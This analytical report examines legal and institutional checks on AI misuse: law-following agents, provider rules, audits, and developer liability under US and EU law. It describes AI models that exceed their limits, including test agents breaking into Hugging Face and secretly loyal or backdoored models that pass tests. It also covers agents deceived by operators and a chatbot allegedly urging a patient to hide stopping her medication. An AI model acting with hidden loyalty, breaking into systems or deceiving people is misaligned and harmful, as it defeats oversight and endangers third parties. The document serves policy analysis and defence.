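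In the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo says that people who fear small groups are really worried about decentralised AI, while people who fear large groups are worried about centralised AI.

### When a leader no longer needs people to agree

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) develop the second worry in *AI-Enabled Coups*. A leader has always needed many people, including soldiers, officials and technicians, to seize power or keep it illegally. Some may refuse, leak the plan or work slowly on purpose, and a leader who expects this may never try. If AI can do their jobs, a very small group could take power even in an established democracy.

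The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could build systems that are secretly loyal to him or her, pass every test, and act on that loyalty only later. Or a few officials could keep the strongest abilities in hacking, persuasion, strategy or weapons design to themselves and build up power until nobody could stop them.

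Copies of one model are a weaker check than the same number of people, because they are likely to respond alike. Suppose an unlawful order needs 20 officials, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of refusing. The chance that all 20 comply is about 12 per cent (0.9^20). If 20 copies of a model do the work instead, and there is a 10 per cent chance that they all refuse and otherwise they all comply, the chance that all comply is 90 per cent. Real officials influence one another, so 12 per cent is too low, but the gap would remain large. Uniformity would help if developers had trained the model to refuse such orders reliably, because then no copy would comply.

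Refusals can make a plot risky even if most people obey, because a few leaks can be enough. People often do obey unlawful orders, and history has many examples. In the tax experiment, about a quarter of the human agents asked to cheat fully did so for a small bonus, and a soldier who fears punishment is under far more pressure than that.

The danger becomes more urgent as AI becomes able to do more of these jobs. By Anthropic's estimate, agents already did most of the tactical work in the GTG-1002 campaign, so its operators needed fewer hackers who might have exposed it. Replacing an army would take much longer, and a government would need people to fund, build and install the systems. Those people can insist on safeguards while their cooperation is still necessary, which is a good reason to settle the safeguards early.

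### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

A direct way to prevent misuse by owners is to build agents that won't break the law for anyone. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that the law should impose duties directly on AI agents and require developers to design them to comply, especially in government. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. O'Keefe and colleagues call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and think that a government staffed by them would be much more prone to tyranny.

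The idea of law-following AI has an old precedent in the law on people who act for others. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025), a critical assessment of the proposal, explains that this law assumes a human agent must obey the law whatever the employer wants, so that employers cannot profit by having somebody else do their wrongdoing. The assumption doesn't hold for computer agents because they have no legal duties of their own.

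The paper also proposes the law as an answer to whose values an agent should follow. Elected legislatures make laws, so laws have a legitimacy that a company's own moral code lacks. People can look the law up in statutes and court decisions, and courts settle disagreements about what it means. Current models can read laws as written, so nobody has to translate them into code first.

The case for requiring AI agents to obey the law is strongest in government, because punishment after the fact works poorly there. Officials often have legal immunity, the state may pay their damages, and a president may pardon them. AI agents also don't fear prison or disgrace. In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) want agents to be proven to obey the law, even when instructed not to, before they receive any government power.

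It is uncertain whether such agents would refuse reliably. A general instruction to obey the law resembles the general reminder about fairness in the delegation experiments, which was less effective than a ban on one specific act. GUI-Owl's failure shows that a model can identify an instruction as harmful and still carry it out, so a good score on a law exam does not show that an agent will refuse illegal instructions.

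An official could also deceive the agent, as GTG-1002's operators did when they hid their purpose from Claude. The official could say that a judge had approved a search when no judge had, so the agent would need a way to check, such as direct access to the court's records. Splitting a job into parts can also deceive an agent. Posting one favourable review may be legal, but posting a thousand from one agent is fraud, and an agent that judges each review separately will find nothing wrong. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the wider problem that existing law was not made for actions that are harmless from one person but damaging at the speed and scale of AI. Many laws also depend on what a person intended, a concept that is hard to apply to a machine.

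More than forty scholars discussed the proposal in Cambridge in August 2025, and *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports their criticisms. One is that lawyers disagree about whether to follow a law's wording or its purpose, so somebody has to choose for the agent. If the government's own legal office chooses, a leader can get unlawful orders declared lawful and the agent will carry them out. The agent could instead predict what a court would decide. That seems safer, but it gives little guidance where no court has ruled on anything similar, and a leader who is seizing power may well be doing something new.

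Another criticism is that an agent could obey the law too strictly. People tolerate many laws, such as speed limits, partly because nobody enforces them perfectly. If millions of agents followed every rule exactly, rules that officials rarely enforce would suddenly bind everyone. The workshop's participants also worried that an agent might, for instance, learn to refuse men more often than women because it had picked up that men commit more violent crime.

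These criticisms apply mostly to minor laws, so they support a narrower version of the proposal. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves emphasize core parts of constitutional and criminal law. An agent that refuses to help cancel an election or jail people without trial needs fewer subtle judgements than one that must apply the whole tax code.

A harder objection is that a law can itself be abusive. Sun and colleagues defined misuse as anything whose outcome breaks the regulations they had chosen, and one of their categories includes advocating against marriage and childbearing. An agent that followed those regulations would refuse to help a woman explain online why she doesn't want children. Law-following agents restrain a leader who breaks the law, unless the leader has the law changed first. This weakness is smaller in a country with free elections and independent courts, where changing the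 law takes other people's consent. In a dictatorship, such agents could make censorship more thorough.

### Rules that bind the provider

O'Keefe and colleagues note that AI companies already instruct their agents to follow the law. A provider could also publish a list of requests its agents will refuse from anyone, including its own executives. It could state who may use versions without refusals and log every use of them.

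Publishing the rules helps because other people can then hold the provider to them. An employee who sees an executive ask for a version the rules forbid knows it is a breach and can tell the board or a journalist. Without a published rule, the employee may assume that somebody approved the request.

But a company that writes its own rules can rewrite them, and it can leave out the settings that matter most. OpenAI's monitoring software did not cover the tests in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, and rules for customers would not have covered them. The provider therefore needs explicit rules for its own research and internal use, and a law would have to back those rules for them to bind a determined chief executive.

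Such rules also become harder to enforce as agents replace the staff who might report a breach. A company with 50 employees and thousands of agents has far fewer potential witnesses than one with 5,000 employees, unless the agents can report to somebody outside the company. But a mistaken agent could then send confidential records to strangers.

A company's rules cannot stop a government that has the power to override them. The June order at least became public, and Anthropic explained it to its customers. If a government ordered a provider to supply an unrestricted model and keep quiet about it, the provider's published rule would mislead the public. A legal duty to inform a court or a legislative committee would protect the public better, though it depends on those bodies being independent.

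### Outside auditors

Outsiders have already found things that providers missed or had not disclosed. METR and Redwood Research, for example, found a flaw in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, but they could examine only what the company let them see. An auditor with a legal right of access would be in a stronger position than one who needs the company's permission.

Auditors can check whether a provider follows its published rules by looking at access records and interviewing staff. Secret loyalties are much harder to find. If a model behaves normally except when it meets a hidden trigger, and one in a million test questions contains that trigger, an auditor who asks 10,000 random questions has about a 1 per cent chance of hitting it. Researchers have already hidden such a backdoor in an open-weight model, so the attack is technically feasible. Auditors would do better to examine how the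 provider trained the model, including what data it used and who could change that data.

Governments are the hardest to audit because they can classify what their agents do. A private auditor cannot demand military records. Only a court, a legislature or an inspector with legal powers could do that, and a leader who wants to seize power will try to weaken those bodies first. Audits are probably most useful before a government buys an agent, when it can still decline the purchase.

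### Spreading capability more widely

If several groups have comparable agents, none can easily dominate the rest. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI projects to share their strongest systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from more than one independent provider, so that a secret loyalty in one company's model would affect only part of the state. Buying from several providers gives less protection if the government itself is the danger, because it can put the same pressure on all of them.

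Publishing model parameters is the most complete way to spread capability, but it also helps scammers and would-be poisoners. One of the two fears that Ngo describes is therefore a reason to publish, and the other is a reason not to. Even with publication, the owners of the best hosted models would be some months ahead.

Some capabilities are much more useful for restraining power than for attacking strangers. A legislature could use strong agents to read a government's budget, a court to go through a million seized emails, and a newspaper to trace payments to officials. None of these tasks requires help with viruses or breaking into networks. Providers could guarantee parliaments, courts and the press access to these abilities, under contracts that the executive cannot cancel, while continuing to limit the few abilities that would let a small group kill many people.

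## Developer liability for what agents do and for what AI advises

Lawsuits can also push AI companies to prevent misuse. If a developer has to pay for harm done with its AI, preventing the harm may cost less than compensating the victims. This doesn't require a regulator, because victims bring the cases and have their own reasons to look for evidence. *AB 316* (2025), the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of a bill on AI and lawsuits, describes the effect as "a direct financial incentive to prioritize safety".

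The size of the incentive depends on how often victims win:

Developer's saving from a safeguard = harm prevented × share of that harm the developer would have had to pay for

Suppose a safeguard costs $2 million a year and prevents $10 million of harm. If victims would have recovered 60 per cent of their losses from the developer, the safeguard saves the developer $6 million and is worth buying. If they would have recovered only 10 per cent, it saves $1 million, and a company that looks only at its own costs won't buy it. The percentages are invented, but American victims probably have a better chance of recovering their losses from the developer when an AI carried out the harmful act than when it advised the person who did.

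### What a victim has to prove

Most claims against AI companies rest on negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *AB 316* (2025), explains that the victim must show that the defendant had a duty of care and caused the injury by breaching it. A defendant breaches the duty by creating an unreasonable risk of foreseeable harm, as an AI provider might by leaving a known jailbreak unfixed for months.

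Product liability covers harm caused by defective goods. In its strict form, the victim does not have to show that the manufacturer was careless. If a kettle explodes because of a fault, the manufacturer pays even if its factory took every sensible precaution. When the complaint is about a product's design, American plaintiffs often point to a safer design that the manufacturer could have used.

Under either theory, the victim must prove causation. This means showing that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct and that the link between the two is close enough. A deliberate act by a third person can break that link, which is why a shop that sells a hammer is not liable for a murder committed with it. But the link may survive if the crime was foreseeable and the defendant had a duty to guard against it, as when a security firm leaves a gate open.

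AI advice can cause harm only through a person who reads it and decides what to do. When an agent causes harm, the developer's software does the damage, though a person may have chosen the goal.

### Books that gave dangerous advice

American courts dealt with harmful advice long before chatbots. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the plaintiffs needed liver transplants after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to pick and eat wild mushrooms. They sued the publisher and lost in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court whose territory includes California. LSD.law's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, a summary for law students, explains that the ideas in a book are not a "product" for strict liability, and that a publisher has no duty to check a book's accuracy.

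The judges contrasted the mushroom guide with a navigation chart for pilots, which other courts had treated as a product. They likened the chart to a compass and the guide to a book about using one. They also suggested that software that fails to do its job might count as a product. A chatbot is hard to classify under this distinction because it is software whose job is to produce text.

The Ninth Circuit followed *Winter* two years later in *Sinai v. Mitchell Books*, a dispute over car repair manuals. It again found that the publishers had no duty to investigate whether the manuals were accurate.

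In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), by contrast, a federal appeals court allowed a lawsuit against a publisher to proceed. Paladin had published a manual for contract killers, and a hired murderer followed many of its instructions when he killed three people in Maryland. The victims' relatives sued Paladin for aiding and abetting the murders. Paladin accepted, for the purposes of its free-speech defence, that it had intended criminals to use the book, and the court held that the First Amendment did not bar the claim. Paladin later settled.

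A publisher is therefore fairly safe from liability for carelessness about facts, but not for intentionally helping killers. AI developers fall between these cases because they do not want their users to commit crimes but know from their own monitoring that some do.

The comparison with books also has a weakness, because a publisher sells the same text to readers it never meets, while a chatbot answers one person, often after that person has explained what the answer is for. Jay Edelson, a lawyer for victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting, relies on this difference. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that the case is not about someone typing "Where can I buy a gun?" into Google.

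### Chatbots in court

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. She argued that the app was a defective product. The company replied that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's words because the public has a right to receive them.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* go ahead. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. She allowed the product liability claims to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas or expressions in it. Under that approach, a missing age check could be a defect, while an offensive remark by a character might not be. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning.

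In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old claim that ChatGPT encouraged his suicide, and they accuse the company of defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI answered that he had broken its terms of use and got around its safeguards, and that ChatGPT had told him more than 100 times to seek help. That is mainly an argument about causation, but it also bears on the design claim, because a product that detected the danger that often could perhaps have ended the conversation.

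IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports on a newer suit, in which a family claims that ChatGPT planned how their daughter could stop taking her seizure medicine over about 25 days and urged her to hide this from her doctors. Their lawyers point out that OpenAI's published rules for its models don't let users override the ban on reproducing copyrighted text, but give less weight to the guidance on medical advice. They argue that the company therefore knew how to build a firm limit. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said the model had since been discontinued. The claims have not yet been proved.

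These cases concern harm to the user. When the user harms somebody else, the developer can also cite the user's crime in its defense. OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

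Developers might also invoke Section 230, a 1996 American law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post on it. It protects a forum from liability for its members' comments. It fits chatbots badly because they compose their own answers. Character Technologies did not rely on it in its motion to dismiss. A developer might have a better argument where its chatbot only repeats someone else's web page.

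No American appeals court seems to have decided yet whether a developer is liable for its chatbot's advice. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, in coordinated but separate cases that resemble earlier ones against Meta.

### The legal theories in the Tumbler Ridge suits

The suits over Tumbler Ridge allege that OpenAI failed to tell the police about a user it had banned for violent conversations, and that ChatGPT was badly designed and encouraged her. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* reports that the province accuses OpenAI of negligence and of providing an unsafe product. The province's complaint has eight counts, and it wants OpenAI to pay for the emergency response and a new school and to change ChatGPT.

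Americans generally have no duty to stop a stranger from committing a crime, so the plaintiffs in the first complaint must give a reason why OpenAI had one. The closest precedent is probably *Tarasoff* (1976), in which California's highest court held that a therapist whose patient threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. State lawmakers later narrowed this duty to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim. If a judge compared OpenAI to a therapist, the outcome could depend largely on whether the shooter's chats identified a victim. OpenAI's lawyers say that no message named the school, but the full logs were not yet public in early December.

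A duty to warn could also discourage monitoring. OpenAI is in a weaker position than a company that never reads its users' chats, because its staff read and discussed the chats at issue. If courts held companies liable only for dangers they had noticed, companies could reduce their liability by monitoring less. A court could avoid this by asking what a careful provider should have known, though it would then have to decide how much monitoring is reasonable.

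The complaint about ChatGPT's design is separate from the question of calling the police. Tom's Hardware reports that the province criticises OpenAI for instructing ChatGPT to "assume best intentions" without first asking the user to clarify them. It also says that OpenAI added a firm rule against violence only in December 2025. According to Infobae, the judge said a central question in the cases is how ChatGPT responded to a user who said she was a minor with mental health problems.

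This use of published rules may discourage companies from publishing them. The more precisely a company writes down its rules, the more material it gives plaintiffs, so some lawyers will probably advise their clients to publish less. That would make it harder for outsiders to hold companies to their rules.

The province's accusation of "aiding and abetting a mass shooting" looks like its weakest claim. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court refused to hold social media companies liable for aiding a terrorist attack merely because the terrorists' organisation used their services. The court looked for conscious and culpable participation in the wrongdoing. Paladin had accepted that it meant to help criminals, but OpenAI has not. ChatGPT's individual answers may give the province a stronger case than the victims had in *Taamneh*, but the province would still need to show more than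 carelessness.

OpenAI first wants the cases moved out of California. It argues that British Columbia's courts are better suited because the shooting raises questions about local policing, mental health treatment, firearms rules and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). OpenAI may also use these issues later to argue that others share the blame. The province replied in November that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal reviews, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*).

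In a copyright case in Ontario, OpenAI had argued the reverse, that American courts were clearly more appropriate. Oyen Wiggs Green & Mutala's *Goliath v. Goliath* (2026) reports that Ontario's appeal court rejected this argument. OpenAI could sincerely hold both positions, since the cases have little in common. But the choice of country affects how much a developer might have to pay. Engadget notes that suing in California could lead to larger payments, and Canada's highest court has capped compensation for pain and suffering since 1978.

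The two sides had tried to settle before the latest suits. *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reports that the premier of British Columbia blames OpenAI for walking away from mediation. By early December, the press had reported no ruling on whether the cases could proceed. The judge's order of 3 December concerned only how much of the record to make public.

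### When the AI acts

Air Canada's website chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a discount for a funeral trip after flying. When he asked for the money, the company argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and ordered Air Canada to pay him $812.02.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has since ruled out this defence. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI may not argue that it caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers the developer, a company that adapts the model, and the customer who uses an agent.

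The law changes less than this suggests. The Senate analysis found no defendant who had used the argument successfully, and the Assembly committee wrote that the bill does not alter the basis for liability. A victim must still prove negligence or a defect. Defendants can also present evidence about causation, whether the harm was foreseeable, and other people's share of the fault.

That exception came after pressure from business. The industry group TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. In May 2025 the Assembly committee had quoted an earlier analysis, according to which the bill would stop defendants from arguing that an AI "acted unforeseeably". Under the final text, a developer cannot tell a California jury that the agent acted by itself, but it can make the very similar argument that no reasonable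 company would have expected the agent to do what it did.

The defence that the harm was unforeseeable should weaken with experience. In 2024, a developer could perhaps have argued that no one could foresee an agent under test breaking into a real company. That would be much harder to argue after the Hugging Face break-in, and after Anthropic, Google and Meta reported break-ins of their own.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) draws on agency law, the old rules about people who act for others, to ask how a developer or user should be held responsible for an AI. He does not claim that an AI is an agent in the legal sense.

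Under agency law, whether an employer is liable for a worker's wrongs depends on how much control the employer has over the worker. This rule suits AI agents poorly, because a company could reduce its liability by controlling its agents less. Kolt suggests asking instead who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it. The developer is usually well placed to do both, because it has the results of safety tests, can change the agent's design, and has more money than most users.

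He finds another rule more useful, under which an employer is liable for negligence "in selecting, training, retaining, supervising, or otherwise controlling" the person who did the harm. A comparable rule for AI would cover a company's decisions before and during an agent's work. Under such a rule, victims of the GTG-1002 campaign could have asked whether Anthropic had watched its agents carefully enough, and Anthropic could have replied that it detected the spies, banned them and warned organisations. That reply would not help under strict liability, which is a reason to prefer negligence if the aim is to encourage good monitoring.

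Kolt doubts that the usual rule limiting liability to foreseeable harm suits agents that behave unpredictably. He also warns that if the higher standard of care expected of specialists applies to agents built for one field, well-funded developers may avoid building them and leave them to smaller firms that make less safe ones.

### Attacks that nobody intended

In most lawsuits over AI agents, the developer, the customer and the companies in between can blame one another. OpenAI would have little room to blame anyone else for the Hugging Face attack, because it built the agents, ran them and set their task. If a court applied Kolt's version of the negligence rule, it would look at OpenAI's choice to switch off the classifiers, its failure to use its monitoring software on the tests, and its decision to carry on after the June alert.

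It is harder to say what Hugging Face could recover. American negligence law often denies compensation for purely financial loss, such as the wages of staff who investigate a break-in. Hugging Face could claim that the agents trespassed on its computers, but in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003) California's highest court held that such a claim requires damage to the computers or their functioning. The most obvious legal theories may therefore fit poorly when an agent copies a company's data without damaging its machines.

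Computer-crime law is an even worse fit. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. The spies behind GTG-1002 plainly did that using Claude, but nobody at OpenAI intended to enter Hugging Face's systems. Courts normally judge a company's intent by what the people who work for it intended, and an AI model is not one of those people. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if staff had known that agents were inside another company's network and had let them continue.

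Victims can also sue under the Act, but not over negligent software design. A developer may therefore escape liability when its agents break in by accident, though a teenager who broke in deliberately would be liable. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, two Yale law professors whom Kolt cites, argue that the law should judge AI agents by objective standards because the agents have no intentions. They also think that using an AI agent in place of a person should not reduce anyone's duty of care. That approach works well for compensation but would be harsh in criminal law, because people could go to prison for acts they neither chose nor knew about.

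### The new European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI, as a product, whether the software runs on the user's machine or on a provider's servers. Someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. If the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court may presume a defect or a causal link that the victim has shown to be likely. A court can also order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If the manufacturer refuses, the court may presume a defect.

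This would help someone injured by an agent, because they would not have to explain what happened inside the model. An agent that wrecked someone's home heating system would be a fairly ordinary defective product.

Liability for advice is less certain. According to the directive's introductory text, information is not a product, and the rules should not apply to the content of digital files, such as e-books. In 2021 the EU's highest court similarly held, under the old directive, that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader was hurt.

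A chatbot's developer will rely on that decision. The victim will answer that the newspaper was paper with words printed on it, whereas the chatbot is a product whose purpose is to give good answers. The victim's argument seems stronger when the fault is in the system, such as a safety filter that stops working in long conversations, than when a single answer is wrong. The judge in *Garcia* drew a similar line.

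The directive has two limits in misuse cases. It compensates people for injury, damaged personal property and lost personal data, so a company such as Hugging Face cannot claim under it. Courts also judge defects by the safety the public is entitled to expect in reasonably foreseeable use, which may not include use by a determined criminal. Someone else's crime does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect contributed to the harm, but there must still be a defect. A hijacked agent with poor security would probably count as defective, while an agent that obeyed a clever liar might not.

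The EU's AI Act instead imposes duties on companies in advance. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that the Act's drafters assumed a person would stand between an AI system and its effects, and paid relatively little attention to malicious misuse of agents. Companies that sign the accompanying code of practice for general-purpose models commit to much more protection against misuse, but signing is voluntary. If the mandatory duties are weak, victims will also find it harder to show a defect by proving that a company broke a safety rule.

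### The same harm done twice

Suppose a care home fires a man, and he decides to wipe its medication schedule in revenge. A resident misses her insulin and spends a week in hospital.

In one version, he tells a hosted agent that he manages the home's computers and asks it to delete the schedule. The agent tries an old password, gets in and deletes the schedule. In the other, he asks a chatbot how to tell whether an old password still works and where such programs keep their records. He then does the rest himself.

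| The developer's position | An agent deleted the schedule | The man deleted it, using advice |
|---|---|---|
| Free-speech defence | Weak, because logging in and deleting files is conduct | Plausible, because the developer supplied information |
| The man's crime breaks the link | Possible, but the developer's software carried out the crime | Much easier to argue |
| Proof that the AI made a difference | The log shows the login and the deletion | The resident must show that he needed the advice |
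| European directive | The agent is a product, though perhaps not a defective one | The developer can say that information is not a product |

The third row matters because the victim in a civil case usually has to show that AI more likely than not caused the harm. AI accounts for more than half of wrongdoers' successes only when its uplift is above 2. The laboratory trial estimated an uplift of 1.42 for novices, so a victim who had only that figure would lose.

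American courts have reasoned this way about medicines. In 1995 the Ninth Circuit required evidence that a morning sickness drug had more than doubled the risk of birth defects before it would attribute particular children's defects to the drug. Chat logs could provide more specific evidence than such an average, for instance by showing that the man had failed for a week before he asked. The resident needs no such argument against the agent's developer on this point, because the agent itself did the deleting.

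She still has to show that the developer was careless or that its agent was defective. The man lied to the agent, as GTG-1002's operators lied to Claude, and a court might find that a reasonable safeguard would not have detected the lie. California's rule on autonomy would not help her much, because he gave the order.

The rule would help her if he had only asked the agent to tidy up some old files and it had wiped the schedule by itself. There would then be no intervening crime, and the developer could not blame the agent's independence, though it could still argue that the deletion was unforeseeable. The developer is probably most exposed to liability in this version, unless it can shift the blame to the home for leaving the old password active.

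### Where liability can misfire

A developer that must pay for the harm its AI's advice causes still collects only part of the value of good advice. Suppose an answer is worth $1 to the average user and earns the developer 5 cents. If one answer in ten million contributes to $1 million of harm, the expected harm is 10 cents an answer. The public gains an average of 90 cents from each answer, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose an average of 5 cents on each one and refuse to answer.

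Liability for advice calls for more caution than liability for acts, mainly because it could lead developers to refuse too often, depriving students and patients of information they have every right to. A developer that fears paying for an agent's break-ins will mostly respond by stopping it from entering systems without permission, which few honest customers need. A sensible rule on advice would allow for ordinary mistakes and target cases where the provider had strong evidence of danger from the user, or gave help that hardly anyone needs for a lawful purpose.

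Liability is a weaker deterrent against very large harms because a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion faces a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of causing $500 billion of damage. The expected harm is $500 million a year, but the company can expect to pay only $50 million, so it would have no financial reason to buy a $100 million safeguard that removed the risk. Lawsuits are therefore poor protection against a deliberate epidemic, even if every victim would win.

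Compulsory insurance could close part of this gap. An insurer that had to pay claims would want to inspect the developer's safeguards and could charge more for weak ones. If it charged every developer the same, insurance would widen the gap, because careless companies would pay no more than careful ones. Insurers may also hesitate to offer coverage, since one flaw in a popular model could produce thousands of claims in the same week. The United States handles a similar problem in nuclear power by requiring plant operators to buy insurance and contribute to a shared fund for larger accidents, and by capping total liability.

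Developer liability is hardest to apply to open-weight models. The European directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity. A court in California could order a company in Beijing to pay damages, but the victim might never collect them. The Californian statute covers anyone who modifies a model, including someone who trains away its refusals, but that person is often anonymous, too poor to pay, or the attacker.

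Strict liability could therefore fall mainly on the providers that can refuse requests, monitor use and ban users, and push some of their customers towards models that nobody supervises. Courts can still reach companies that host open-weight models for a fee, and developers with assets in the victim's country. They can best judge those developers by what they did before releasing their models. A company that retrained its own model for harmful uses and tested the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, would have good evidence of reasonable care. It would be harder to defend a company that measured only how often its model refused harmful requests, because a victim's lawyer could ask whether it knew that users could remove the refusals.
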